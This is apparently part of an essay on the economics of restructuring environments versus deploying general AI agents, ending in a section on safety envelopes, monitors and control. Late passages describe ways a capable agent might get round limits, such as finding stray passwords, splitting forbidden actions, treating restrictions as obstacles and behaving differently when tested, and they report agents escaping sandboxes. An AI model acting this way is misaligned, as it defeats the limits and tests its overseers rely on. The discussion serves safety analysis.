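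Part of the reason is speed. If one trading firm's program can trade by itself while another's has to wait for a person to approve every trade, the first firm will usually get the better price. Gwern also argued that agents would be better at thinking. A system trying to answer a question has to choose which facts to look up, which experiment to run and how long to keep calculating. These choices are actions too, and a system that learns to make them well should give better answers than one that passively processes whatever it receives. Competing companies and governments would therefore find it hard to stick to tools.

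In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that a large collection of AI services could provide everything people want from a very capable AI system. Each service would do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a part, with limited time and resources. One of those tasks would be developing new services, so the collection as a whole could learn to do anything and could even speed up AI research, although no single system in it would have broad goals of its own.

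These positions are partly compatible. Gwern was criticising systems that leave every action to a person, while Drexler allowed services to act and even to be agents, as long as their tasks were limited. A program with permission to fix one fault, run the tests and stop could satisfy both. Gwern and Drexler differ over whether such limits reduce performance so much that competition will lead developers to remove them.

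The agents of 2025 and 2026 have largely proved Gwern right about the value of acting. The leading coding systems used to just suggest code for a programmer to paste in. They now test and correct their own changes, which is a large part of why they can finish long jobs. Models that decide how long to reason before answering also fit Gwern's argument about thinking. Limits also reduced performance in the business tests by Bechard and colleagues, where agents did far better with a terminal than with ready-made tools, although much of the difference came from missing tools and not from the limits themselves.

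Drexler's account is more accurate about how people organise the work. Nicholas Carlini's C compiler, for example, came from many separate sessions, with tests to keep the work consistent. No single agent had to understand the whole job or work on it from beginning to end. AI companies also sell access to one model for a vast number of separate tasks, each with its own instructions and permissions.

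But developers produced this variety with general-purpose models, whereas Drexler's picture would lead one to expect a specialised system for each service. The same model can translate a contract, fix a program and plan a holiday. Broad training turned out to help with individual tasks, as it did for Figure's robots, and giving one capable model a thousand different instructions is easier than building a thousand models.

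Task length also matters. If a task is limited to ten minutes, a person has many chances to check what the service is doing. An agent that works for days on a "bounded" task may make thousands of decisions before anyone looks at the result. Until the task ends, the system behaves much like the independent agent that Drexler thought people could do without. So far, the evidence supports using agents but doesn't show that anyone needs a single agent with unlimited scope.

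### General models, general agents and narrow envelopes

A **general model** is a trained network that can contribute to many kinds of task. It can act in the world only if somebody connects it to a body or a computer and passes its outputs on as actions. Figure's Index-trained model is fairly general in this sense, but the company trained it further on each of the three chores before the test. The resulting model could work in many different homes, but only on those three chores.

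To take on varied tasks in unprepared settings, a **general agent** needs such a model, ways to act, permission to use them, some memory of what it has done, and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. The best software agents of late 2026 come close to this on a computer, but no robot does in a house. For example, a model may be able to explain how to repair a tap but be unable to do the repair because the robot it controls can't hold the spanner.

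A company can also use a general model inside a narrow envelope. Suppose a shop builds a customer service assistant from a leading language model, but lets it only look up orders and issue refunds of up to $50. The model is capable of writing a legal brief or a computer game, but the assistant could at most show the result to the customer. The shop uses the model's generality to understand whatever people type, and relies on the envelope to limit what the assistant can do in response.

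Advocates of general-purpose machines often conflate general models with agents that have unrestricted access. The success of general models is strong evidence that companies will stop training a separate model for every task, but weaker evidence that they will want agents with free access to everything, because a general model also makes a restricted environment more useful. The shop no longer has to limit its customers to fixed phrases, and BMW can put a robot into a gap on its production line without designing a new machine for it.

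Such an envelope is easier to change than a physical one. If the shop raises the refund limit or connects the assistant to its bank account, the same model can immediately do more without further training, whereas removing a dishwasher's door doesn't enable it to do other chores.

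## When rebuilding the environment is cheaper

Rebuilding a workplace for machines can be cheaper than using a general-purpose agent, because the simpler machines it allows may cost less to run and get stuck less often. But the company has to recover the cost of rebuilding from the work done in that one workplace, while the developer of a general-purpose agent can spread its cost over many.

### A break-even condition

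Suppose an industry has S sites, which together will do T tasks over the life of their equipment. It can rebuild every site for narrow machines at a cost of e per site, or pay G for the development of a general agent that can work in the sites as they are. Each task costs c to run. A share x of the tasks are exceptions, and each exception costs a further h, usually because a person has to deal with it. With n for the narrow machines and g for the general agent, the total costs are:

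- Rebuilding: S·e + T(cₙ + xₙ·h)
- General agent: G + T(c_g + x_g·h)

Setting the first total below the second and dividing by T gives the condition for rebuilding to be cheaper. Here v is the number of tasks per site, or T/S:

e/v < G/T + (c_g − cₙ) + (x_g − xₙ)·h

The left side is the cost of rebuilding a site, spread over the tasks at that site. The right side is the cost of developing the agent, spread over the tasks at every site, plus any extra cost of running and rescuing the agent.

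Some invented figures show how this works. Let the agent cost $5 billion to develop and the industry have 5 billion tasks, so development comes to $1 per task. Let the narrow machines cost $0.20 less per task to run, and let both options have the same share of exceptions. The industry could consist of a few large sites or many small ones:

| | 100 large sites | 1,000 small sites |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per site | 50 million | 5 million |
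| Cost of rebuilding one site | $20 million | $8 million |
| Cost of rebuilding all sites | $2 billion | $8 billion |
| Rebuilding cost per task | $0.40 | $1.60 |
| Agent's development and extra running cost per task | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| Cheaper option | Rebuilding, by $4 billion | Agent, by $2 billion |

A small site costs less than half as much to rebuild as a large one, but it has only a tenth of the work over which to spread that cost. For the same reason, automated ports need to handle millions of containers a year, and a small shop would struggle to justify a floor of Kiva robots.

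The result is also very sensitive to exceptions, and a small difference in reliability can matter more than a large difference in the price of the machines. If each exception costs $20 and the agent gets stuck on 10% of tasks while the narrow machines get stuck on 1%, exceptions add $1.80 per task to the agent's cost relative to the narrow machines, and rebuilding is cheaper even at the small sites. If the work is so irregular that the narrow machines get stuck on 6% of tasks and the agent on 1%, the agent is cheaper even at the large sites.

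The figure for e has to include upkeep, which is easy to underestimate. Farm fences, which save people from watching their animals, are an old example. According to figures Autor cites, American fences in 1872 were worth about as much as all the country's livestock, and repairing them cost more each year than all levels of government combined collected in taxes.

### A camera for one bakery

Similar arithmetic explains why companies often don't buy machines that could do a job. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year. About 6% of their work is checking that ingredients haven't spoiled. A camera and a trained vision system might be able to do this, but they would save at most about $14,000 a year, much less than they would cost to develop, install and maintain.

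Svanberg and colleagues extended this comparison to the US economy outside farming. They searched official descriptions of occupations and found 414 tasks that a computer vision system might do. They surveyed people who knew the work to find out how accurate a system would have to be, and estimated what it would cost a firm to build one and run it for five years. At the prices of the time, the work worth automating accounted for only 23% of the wages that firms paid for these tasks.

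Much of the difficulty is in reaching high accuracy. Under Svanberg and colleagues' equation for training data, halving a system's error rate takes about 320 times as many examples. A firm also has to retrain the system from time to time because the things the system looks at change. The data and the retraining cost nearly as much for a bakery with five employees as for one with 5,000.

A bakery might avoid the need for such accuracy by changing the task. It could buy flour in sealed bags with a printed date and scan the date instead of inspecting the flour. Svanberg and colleagues assumed that tasks would stay as they were, so their 23% excludes tasks that become worth automating once someone makes them easier.

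Two years later, several of the same researchers published a different estimate in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), whose model lets firms choose how much of a task to automate. A hospital, for example, could use a system to separate normal scans from abnormal ones and leave radiologists to examine the abnormal ones. In terms of the cost model above, the firm chooses x, the share of cases it passes to people. Because each improvement in accuracy costs more than the last, the cheapest x is often well above zero.

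Li and colleagues found that firms could profitably automate about 11% of the labour cost of vision tasks, mostly by automating tasks in part. The 2024 and 2026 figures come from different models, so the lower one doesn't mean that automation became less attractive. According to a summary by MIT IDE, the university's research group on the digital economy, the share worth automating is less than 4% of all US labour compensation. These estimates cover only computer vision and exclude any improvement in the quality of the work.

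Both studies found that far more automation is worthwhile if many firms share one system and split its fixed costs. In 2024, Neil Thompson, a co-author of the first study, said that automating vision tasks would take decades to become worthwhile for firms even if costs fell by 20% a year, MIT IDE reported. He was thinking of firms that build systems for their own use. Sharing matters more now because a bakery, for example, can send a photograph of its flour to a general model that somebody else has already trained. It still has to pay for the camera, the setup and each use, but not for collecting thousands of pictures of spoiled flour.

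But automation can also be cheap without general models. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) assesses whether available technology can take over tasks at an acceptable cost in different countries. It records separately whether AI is essential to each task, because conventional software, optimisation or robotics can automate many of them.

### Why factories were slow to electrify

Svanberg and colleagues cite the adoption of electricity as a case where longer-term adjustments mattered much more than the effects they modelled. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains what factories had to change. In a typical 19th-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in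 use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

Factory owners first adopted electricity in the least disruptive way, by replacing the steam engine with a large motor and keeping the shafts and belts. From the 1890s some factories divided their machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and its own motor. Eventually engineers removed the shafts and gave every machine its own motor, which was known as unit drive.

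Unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor, looked extravagant because it often needed five to seven times the total motor capacity of group drive. Machines in a group seldom all need full power at once, so a shared motor can be fairly small, but a motor that drives one machine must be large enough for that machine's peak load. Saving energy was a weak reason to buy the extra capacity, since driving the machinery made up less than a tenth of production costs.

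The main benefit came from rearranging the factory. Without overhead shafts, owners could place machines in the order the work was done and use travelling cranes to carry materials between them. Devine quotes a 1901 summary of manufacturers' reports, in which output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These reports came from firms that were pleased with their motors and told engineering societies about them, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

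Even so, electrification took decades. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery in 1899 and 25% in 1909. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts the share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

In a 1990 article quoted at length in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023), the economic historian Paul David attributed the delay mainly to the "unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants" built around steam and water power. An owner with a working factory has already paid for the building, so a new one has to save enough in running costs to cover its entire price. If the owner needs a new factory anyway, the savings only have to cover the difference in price between the two designs. David also pointed out that architects and engineers had to work out how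 to apply the general idea to many kinds of factory in many places, and that it took time to train enough people to do this.

Some factories never made the change. One shoe factory in Maine was still turning its line shafts with an electric motor in 1962, according to a former employee whom Devine cites.

American manufacturing productivity grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after three decades of growth below 1%. Better factory layouts were not the only cause. David and Wright give much of the credit to electrification, but they also describe cheaper power from utilities, the spread of assembly lines and a sharp rise in wages after mass immigration from Europe ended. Higher wages made any labour-saving design more attractive, and plentiful investment let companies build new plants.

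### A tomato for the machine

Restructuring an environment can include changing the crop, as researchers in California did with the tomato. A picking machine of the 1950s couldn't judge which fruit was ripe, so it had to take the whole crop in one pass, and it couldn't handle the fruit gently. The older varieties bruised easily and ripened over several weeks. People could manage this because they could pick carefully and return to the same plant several times.

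Vegetable Growers News' *Decades of development lead to mechanization of agriculture* (2016) recounts that the engineer Colby Lorenzen and the plant breeder Jack Hanna, both at the University of California, began developing a tomato harvester in 1949. To suit the machine, the university bred a tomato that was tougher and ripened more evenly. Commercial use began in the early 1960s.

Twelve people rode on each of the first harvesters, removing green tomatoes and clods of dirt as the crop went past. Choices (2012), an agricultural economics magazine, reports that machine harvesting took 2.9 hours of labour per ton, 60% less than picking by hand. With the new tomato, workers no longer had to walk the rows and choose each fruit, but they still had to recognise the bad ones. Electronic colour sorters began to take over that job in the mid-1970s.

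California tomato farmers hesitated for a few years and then switched quickly to machines. According to The Henry Ford's *Contradictory Impacts*, machines picked about 0.5% of the state's tomatoes for canning and sauce in 1961, 20% in 1965, 70% in 1966 and 99.9% in 1970. Buyers of these tomatoes don't mind a thick skin. Growers switched so fast partly because they expected trouble finding pickers after the 1964 end of the Bracero programme, which had brought Mexican workers to American farms.

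Breeding a new tomato is expensive, but the university had to do it only once, and every farm could then plant the seeds, whereas each port has to be rebuilt separately. The cost model would therefore be better if it split the cost of restructuring into a design cost D, paid once, and an installation cost e for each site. If D is most of the total, restructuring spreads its costs over many sites, as a general agent does. This is also true of much software, since a company can copy a new interface to every customer for almost nothing.

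In *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*, Schmitz and Seckler (1970) estimated that the gross social return on the harvester's research and development was around 1,000%. They calculated that the return would still have been highly favourable if the displaced pickers had been compensated for their lost wages. But the pickers had no union to demand compensation, and they received none. Dockworkers, by contrast, were organised well enough to win a share of the savings from containers.

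The break-even condition leaves out pickers' lost wages. A farmer counts them as a saving, so a change can be cheaper for the farmer, and even for society as a whole, while leaving thousands of people worse off. FERN, a non-profit food news organisation, reports that the expensive machines favoured large farms and soon displaced 80% of the state's tomato growers too. Activists later sued the university, unsuccessfully, for developing the machine with public money.

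Choices' *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce* calls the overall effect on employment unknown, because the larger harvest also created jobs in processing plants. Some displaced pickers may not have been hired for those jobs. FERN cites one account in which the harvester kept in California a crop that would otherwise have moved to Mexico, so some of the picking jobs might have disappeared even without the machine.

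### When several people have to pay

The cost model treats the industry as if it had a single owner. In practice, one organisation often pays for a change that saves money for another. Suppose a $10 million change to a shared loading area would save each of 20 companies $1 million. Together they would be $10 million better off, but none would pay for it alone, and each would prefer to let the others pay. A general agent avoids this problem because a company can buy one without the others' agreement.

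Companies restructure an environment most readily when they both pay for the change and benefit from it. Amazon owns its warehouses and its robots, so it can rebuild either to suit the other. The automated highway, by contrast, needed governments to pay for lanes and motorists to pay for cars. When the costs and benefits are split between organisations, a large buyer can sometimes order its suppliers to change, as when a retailer insists on barcodes.

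Standards add a second difficulty, since an early adopter has few others to work with. If 10 of 100 ports install container cranes, only 45 of the 4,950 possible routes, or less than 1%, have a crane at both ends. If 50 ports install them, the share is about 25%. The first ports pay as much for their cranes as later ones but get much less use out of them. An industry can therefore keep the old arrangement even when everyone would gain from changing together. The problem is smaller when early adopters trade mostly with each other, which McLean arranged by running his own ships between a few ports.

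Once people have agreed on a standard, changing it may be just as hard. The usual shipping container is a few centimetres too narrow inside for two 1.2-metre European pallets laid end to end across it. Widening it slightly would save space on many journeys, but ships, lorries and cranes worldwide are built for the current size.

A single company can lock itself in as well. Suppose the owner of one of the large sites in the example has spent $20 million on rebuilding, and a general agent then becomes available with no development charge. The owner will still keep the narrow machines, because they cost $0.20 less per task to run and the $20 million has already been spent. But the owner would regret the investment, because a competitor with an unmodified site could use the general agent and avoid the $0.40 per task that the rebuilding cost. A company that expects capable agents soon might therefore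 do better to wait, or to choose changes that it can reverse cheaply.

Restructuring may also take up customers' time. A company that replaces its telephone staff with an online form simplifies its computers' input, partly by having customers categorize their own problems. If this takes each customer an extra minute and their time is worth $12 an hour, it costs them $0.20 each, which equals the narrow machines' entire running-cost advantage in the example. The company's accounts won't reflect that cost unless customers leave because of the extra time.

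### What happens when agents get cheaper

In the example, a single industry paid the agent's entire development cost. If ten industries of the same size used the agent and split that cost, each would pay $0.10 per task for development and $0.20 for the extra running cost. The total of $0.30 is less than the $0.40 per task for rebuilding the large sites, so the agent would be cheaper there too. Here the two approaches are substitutes, meaning that a lower price for one reduces demand for the other.

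But a capable agent can also make rebuilding cheaper by designing the new layout, writing the control software or converting old records. If this reduced the cost of rebuilding each large site from $20 million to $12 million, rebuilding would cost $0.24 per task and would again be cheaper than using the agent. The two approaches would then be complements, meaning that a lower price for one increases demand for the other. For the small sites, the agent would still be cheaper unless the cost of rebuilding each one fell from $8 million to below $1.5 million.

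How much agents can cut the cost of restructuring depends on how much of the work they can do. Redesigning a website is nearly all design and programming, which agents already do well. Rebuilding a warehouse also takes steel, concrete, motors and people to install them. If design and software make up a fifth of a $20 million project, getting them for free would save only $4 million. General agents are therefore likely to speed up restructuring much more in software than in buildings, at least until robots can do much of the construction.

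An agent can even write the narrow program that replaces it. Suppose an agent costs $0.05 for each invoice it reads and enters in a company's accounts. For $20, it could write a program that does the same for invoices in one format, at almost no cost per invoice. The program would recover its cost after about 400 invoices. A company that receives 30,000 invoices a year in that format should have the program written and keep the agent for other formats, but a company that receives only 30 should let the agent read them.

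Cheap agents can also handle the exceptions that remain after a site is rebuilt. If narrow machines get stuck on 5% of tasks and a person charges $20 to resolve each one, exceptions add $1 to the average cost of a task. If an agent can do it for $2, they add only $0.10. Cheaper help favors the option with more exceptions, which will often be the narrow machines. They can then take on jobs that were previously too irregular for them.

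Electric motors and rebuilt factories are a historical example of complements. Motors were more flexible than steam engines because an owner could put one almost anywhere, and that flexibility led companies to rebuild their factories. David and Wright quote the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, who described such technologies as "opening up new opportunities rather than offering complete, final solutions". The comparison is limited because a person still had to run the machine that a motor drove, while a sufficiently capable agent might do the whole job in the old layout. Even so, the agent would probably work faster with its materials close at hand.

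Over time, the relative prices of computing and construction may matter more than either example suggests. Autor cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the cost of a standard set of calculations had fallen at least 1.7 trillion-fold since people did them by hand. The cost of a building has not fallen by anything close to that. If that difference continues, agents will gradually take over work at sites that are too small or too changeable to rebuild, while large, steady sites will keep their special equipment and add agents to it. A home, for example, has few chores that come up often enough to justify a machine with its own enclosed workspace. Dishwashing and laundry do, and most households in rich countries already own a machine for at least one of them.

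## Where the alignment problem moves

Safety may be another reason, besides cost, to choose a narrow machine in a rebuilt setting. People can use a dishwasher without needing to know whether it has the right values. If they restructured enough of the world, perhaps they could get most of what they want from AI without solving the alignment problem for highly capable systems.

The argument has four steps:

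1. A narrow machine can take only a few actions, so it has few ways to do harm.
2. The envelope limits the situations the machine will meet, so its makers can test it on a fair sample of them.
3. The task is simple enough that somebody can check whether the machine succeeded.
4. People can therefore rely on limits and tests, and it matters much less what goal the machine has learned.

An envelope can make a slightly wrong goal safe for as long as the envelope holds. Colour sorters on tomato harvesters, for example, reject green fruit by detecting colour, not ripeness. The difference is harmless on a farm that grows only red tomatoes, but it would ruin the harvest if the farm planted a variety that stays green when ripe.

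### Constraining machines that nobody can explain

Floridi used enveloping to explain why limited machines succeed. The philosopher Scott Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, uses it to decide which machines people should accept. Much of the debate about AI ethics concerns how to make learned systems explain their decisions. Robbins thinks this demand can be self-defeating, because a system that recognises cancerous moles may work well precisely because it doesn't depend on reasons a dermatologist could put into words. Some decisions do call for reasons, such as refusing someone a loan, and there he would consider barring opaque systems altogether. Elsewhere he would let a system stay opaque if people constrain it, which requires knowing five things about it:

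- its training data, since a mole classifier that learned mostly from fair-skinned patients does poorly on darker skin
- its boundaries, meaning the situations it can encounter
- its inputs, such as a single photograph of a mole
- its function, which gives people a standard for measuring how well it works
- its outputs, such as the labels "malignant" and "not malignant"

A machine with harmless outputs can be safe even if we know little else about it. Robbins points out that the Go program AlphaGo could receive live security video from all over the world and would still produce only legal Go moves. A driverless car, by contrast, has endless possible inputs, and its outputs can kill. He concludes that using a dangerous machine is unethical if its envelope is too difficult to build, and he gives driverless cars as an example.

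Waymo's record counts against that verdict. Its cars were in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same streets, even though nobody could list everything the cars might encounter there. A long enough record can partly replace knowledge of a machine's inputs, but somebody has to let the machine run first, and the record covers only the conditions it ran in.

Another of his examples is a system that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest and outputs only "true" or "false". Robbins argues that if it misses a cardiac arrest, the caller is no worse off than without the system. That is correct only if the operator listens as carefully as before. An operator who has learned to trust the system may listen less carefully, and then its mistake can lead to a death. Judging whether the system is safe requires knowing what people will do with its outputs, as well as what the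 outputs are.

Robbins accepts that his requirements would exclude general AI, because nobody could state its inputs and outputs in advance. In 2019 he thought this hardly mattered, since such AI was "not even on the horizon", but software agents have since become general enough that the exclusion matters a great deal.

### Safety in the deployment

Like Robbins, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor look for safety in the conditions of use. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that a model often lacks the context needed to identify harmful requests. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish marketing from fraud. They therefore expect the main protection to come from email filters, secure browsers and trained staff. They make the same argument about misaligned systems, and recommend giving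 an AI system access only to what its task requires, making its actions reversible, and stopping it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold.

These measures don't rely entirely on the model's judgement or on a person approving every action. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that constant approval will either become rubber-stamping or lose out to a faster, less safe competitor.

Traditional safety engineering also assesses a machine in the setting where it will work. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, consider the same humanoid robot in two settings. In a care home, it needs limits on the force it can apply to frail people. In a factory, the most important protection may be a way to disable it before maintenance staff approach. They also describe an electric motor that a carmaker might fit to each wheel or to an axle. Analysing every possible use of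 the motor is harder than analysing one car, and a general model has far more uses than a motor.

But that variety is also a reason to fix some problems in the model. If a model tends to conceal its mistakes, its developer can correct the tendency once. Otherwise, thousands of customers would each have to build something to catch it. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's article *AI safety is not a model property*, seems right to argue that some measures belong in the model and others in the system around it.

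The deployment view also depends on how careful the deployers are. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. They still think extra money would do more good if spent on controlling agents than on alignment, but they don't consider control solved.

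### Specifying the envelope

Even when a narrow machine is safe in its envelope, the alignment problem can reappear in any of four tasks that people still have to do: specifying the envelope, noticing when its conditions no longer hold, taking over when the machine can't continue, and choosing an objective for the system that coordinates it with other machines.

Suppose a hospital buys twenty small robots to carry medicines, meals and blood samples. They follow marked corridors at walking pace and stop if anything is in front of them. Each robot has few actions, known inputs and a task that anyone can check. Dispatch software assigns the trips, and its developers trained it with a reward for fast deliveries.

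The hospital has to write down where and when the robots may travel. Listing the corridors is easy, but conditions such as place and time interact. A robot may use the large lift, and it may work at eight in the morning, but it shouldn't use the large lift at eight in the morning, when porters are taking patients to surgery. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. If nobody writes down the rule about the lift, the software will use the lift whenever that saves time.

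Engineers have the same difficulty with cars and aircraft. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) note that the range of a single condition can be fairly obvious, but the relations between conditions can be almost impossible to define in advance, especially if they involve something as complex as the weather. They propose deriving the domain from recorded data instead. Their method counts a new situation as inside the domain only if it is close enough to situations that engineers have already accepted, so conditions that nobody recorded tend to fall outside. This errs on the side of caution, but the robots would refuse some trips they could make safely.

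Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) add in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that engineers usually choose a learned model because they can't fully specify the conditions. They studied a system that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft, and found that only 64% of its 12,212 training images were within the stated limits on the aircraft's position and angle.

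A complete specification can still describe the wrong thing. According to McDermid and colleagues, safety engineers traditionally focused on failures and assumed that a machine working as intended was safe. Engineers have begun to question that assumption explicitly as machines have become more autonomous. A robot that delivers every meal on time, including to patients who must not eat before an operation, is working as specified. This is a small alignment problem that the robot's lack of intelligence does not solve.

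### Noticing that the conditions have changed

In a bad winter, the hospital puts beds in one of the robots' corridors. The map still shows the corridor as clear. The robots stop in front of the beds, wait and go round them, so the dispatch software records only some slow trips. But the engineers tested the robots among staff who step aside, and the patients now in the corridor may be confused or unsteady.

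*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) explains that a safety claim for an autonomous system applies only within its stated domain. It isn't simple to tell when the system has left that domain. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the car may misread it because the training data contained too few examples. A monitor that checks only the stated conditions would miss this problem.

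Dario and colleagues measured how well three fairly simple monitors could catch such problems. The first compared the aircraft's position and angle with the stated domain. The second checked for images with unusual brightness, colour or detail, and the third for unusual signals inside the runway detector. The detector was wrong on about 20% of the 2,212 test images.

| Monitor | Share of errors caught | Correct results rejected, as a share of all images |
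|---|---|---|
| Stated domain | 23% | 16% |
| Unusual pictures | 20% | 15% |
| Unusual internal signals | 20% | 7% |
| All three together | 48% | 31% |

Together, the three monitors caught about half the errors, but roughly three out of four alarms were false. Dario and colleagues consider this inadequate for safety-critical use. Better monitors would presumably catch more errors with fewer false alarms, but a learned monitor also works reliably only in certain conditions. Christensen and colleagues left learned detectors out of their comparison partly because each would need its own stated domain.

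A machine may leave its domain unnoticed and keep working for a while. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a car that can still drive but could no longer bring itself to a safe stop, which nobody would discover until something else failed. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats such exits as inevitable on open roads, so it requires evidence that the vehicle will recognise an exit and that this will trigger the safe response.

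The hospital also has to decide what a safe response is. Stopping is usually safe for a slow robot, but not if the robot blocks the way to an operating theatre or is carrying blood that has to stay cold.

### Handing over to people out of practice

When the robots can't continue, porters have to take over. Before the robots came, the porters made hundreds of deliveries a day and learned the short cuts, the difficult doors and which samples couldn't wait. Now a few porters handle only the failures. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operators are to take over. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the point to AI agents and adds that newcomers may never acquire the skills. The same could be true of porters hired after the robots arrived.

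*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found fewer precancerous growths after they had become used to it than before. The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time.

Keeping a person in charge of each decision doesn't necessarily prevent the loss. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) sorted a large collection of risk scenarios for AI agents at work. In 17% of them, workers stop questioning or checking what the agent produces, and the study links this loss of skill mainly to agents that assist people rather than replace them. The scenarios aren't recorded incidents, so the percentage doesn't measure how often this happens.

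Regular practice is the obvious remedy. US airlines may use only pilots who have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests sending junior staff tasks just beyond their ability, with AI help that the system gradually withdraws. The hospital could give porters a tenth of the ordinary deliveries. If it has 500 deliveries a day and a robot saves $4 on each, this would cost $200 a day. That expense would look like waste in the accounts until the robots stopped working.

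Rewarding speed makes the handover worse. If calling a porter adds 15 minutes to a delivery, software that has learned to avoid delays will tend to try one more route first. The porter then gets the job later and has less time to put it right.

### The coordinator's objective

Suppose a robot has ten deliveries that take three minutes each and one that takes 30. If it makes the short trips first, the long delivery arrives after 60 minutes and the average wait is about 20 minutes. If it makes the long trip first, that delivery arrives after 30 minutes, but the average wait rises to 45. Software that minimises the average wait will leave the long trip until last, even if that trip carries an urgent blood sample.

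The fault is in the objective, and tests of individual robots can't find it because no robot has broken a rule or left its corridor. Robbins makes a similar point about driverless cars. Each component may have a clear function and known outputs, but people in and around the car experience its turns and braking, so somebody has to assess the whole car as well.

The hospital could give urgent deliveries priority. Staff would then have to label them, and a nurse whose ordinary requests always arrive late would soon learn to mark those as urgent too. A fixed limit, such as 20 minutes for any blood sample, is harder to exploit, but the hospital has to anticipate which deliveries need one.

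The software's decisions can also distort the data it learns from. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) warns about this feedback loop even in relatively simple systems. If a distant ward gets slow service, its staff may start fetching things themselves. The ward then makes fewer requests, and the next version of the software learns to send fewer robots there.

Narayanan and Kapoor mention a well-known failure of this kind, in which a program trained to race a boat circled endlessly, hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. They expect agents that pursue one objective in this way to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world, but an ineffective dispatcher in a hospital is dangerous.

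### A capable agent inside a digital envelope

The dispatch software is still narrow because it can only assign trips. Many companies now put much more capable agents, like the shop assistant with its $50 refund limit, inside digital envelopes.

However, a limit on each action doesn't limit the total, since a thousand $50 refunds still cost $50,000. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that use agents, therefore requires an agent's operating envelope to cover simultaneous actions, the order of actions, total exposure, how long the permission lasts and when to withdraw it. It also notes that an agent's recommendations can have serious effects even if the agent doesn't carry them out. For example, an assistant that can't issue a $500 refund may still persuade an employee to issue it.

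*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) describes a "delegation envelope" with three instructions: act inside it, ask at the boundary, and outside it either refer the matter to someone or do nothing. An action is inside if it satisfies conditions about its meaning, its evidence, the procedure and the institution's authority. Often the system can only estimate whether an action does, so it may act only if

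Pr(action *a* satisfies the conditions) ≥ α(R(*a*))

Here R(*a*) measures how serious the action is, and α is the required confidence, which never falls as seriousness rises. A shop might require 90% confidence for a $10 refund and 99.9% for closing an account. The rule is sensible, but the confidence estimate may come from a language model's own judgement, and a model that misunderstands the request may also misjudge its confidence. The $50 limit is much firmer because the payment system can enforce it without interpreting anything.

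A boundary that stops a simple machine may fail to stop a capable agent because the agent has more ways to respond to it. A fence contains a Kiva robot because nothing in the robot's programming deals with fences. An agent that can write programs and read documentation might find a password in a forgotten file, split a forbidden action into several permitted ones, or ask another agent for help. The designer has to anticipate every such route, since the agent needs only one. Even an agent that isn't hostile might look for one, because developers train agents to get past obstacles and it may treat a security restriction as another obstacle to finishing its task.

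Such an agent may also weaken the testing step of the hopeful argument. A dishwasher runs the same way in a laboratory as in a kitchen, but a model that can recognise a test may behave differently during one. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI as an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help detect it. Even if they are right, a tester has to consider whether the system's good behaviour depends on being tested.

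Leading models don't yet reliably stay within their sandboxes. Agents exceeded their limits several times during tests in 2026, although Kapoor and Narayanan think known precautions would have prevented the most prominent case.

The strongest limits don't depend on the agent's cooperation. An instruction not to read customers' addresses works only if the agent follows it, whereas an agent that never receives the addresses can't leak them. But an agent with too little access may be unable to do its job, like the one that had no tool for ordering an iPad.

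Alignment and limits can support each other. If an agent tries to get around a limit in one task out of 1,000, and the limit fails in one attempt out of 100, a breach occurs once in every 100,000 tasks, or ten times a day for a company running a million tasks daily. Making either the attempts or the failures ten times rarer would reduce this to one breach a day. But the calculation assumes that attempts are no more likely where a limit is weak, and a capable agent may look for weak limits.

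*Grounded Scaling* (2026) argues for making environments deterministic, so that the same action always has the same result, instead of relying on better alignment training. Its reason is that small chances of failure compound over a long job, as they did when Figure's robots put away toys, and better training doesn't change that pattern. Better training can still help a lot, though. Over 100 steps, raising each step's success rate from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance of finishing from 37% to 90%. The argument also addresses only reliability, since a more predictable environment helps an agent complete the wrong task as well as the right one.

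### AI as the designer of environments

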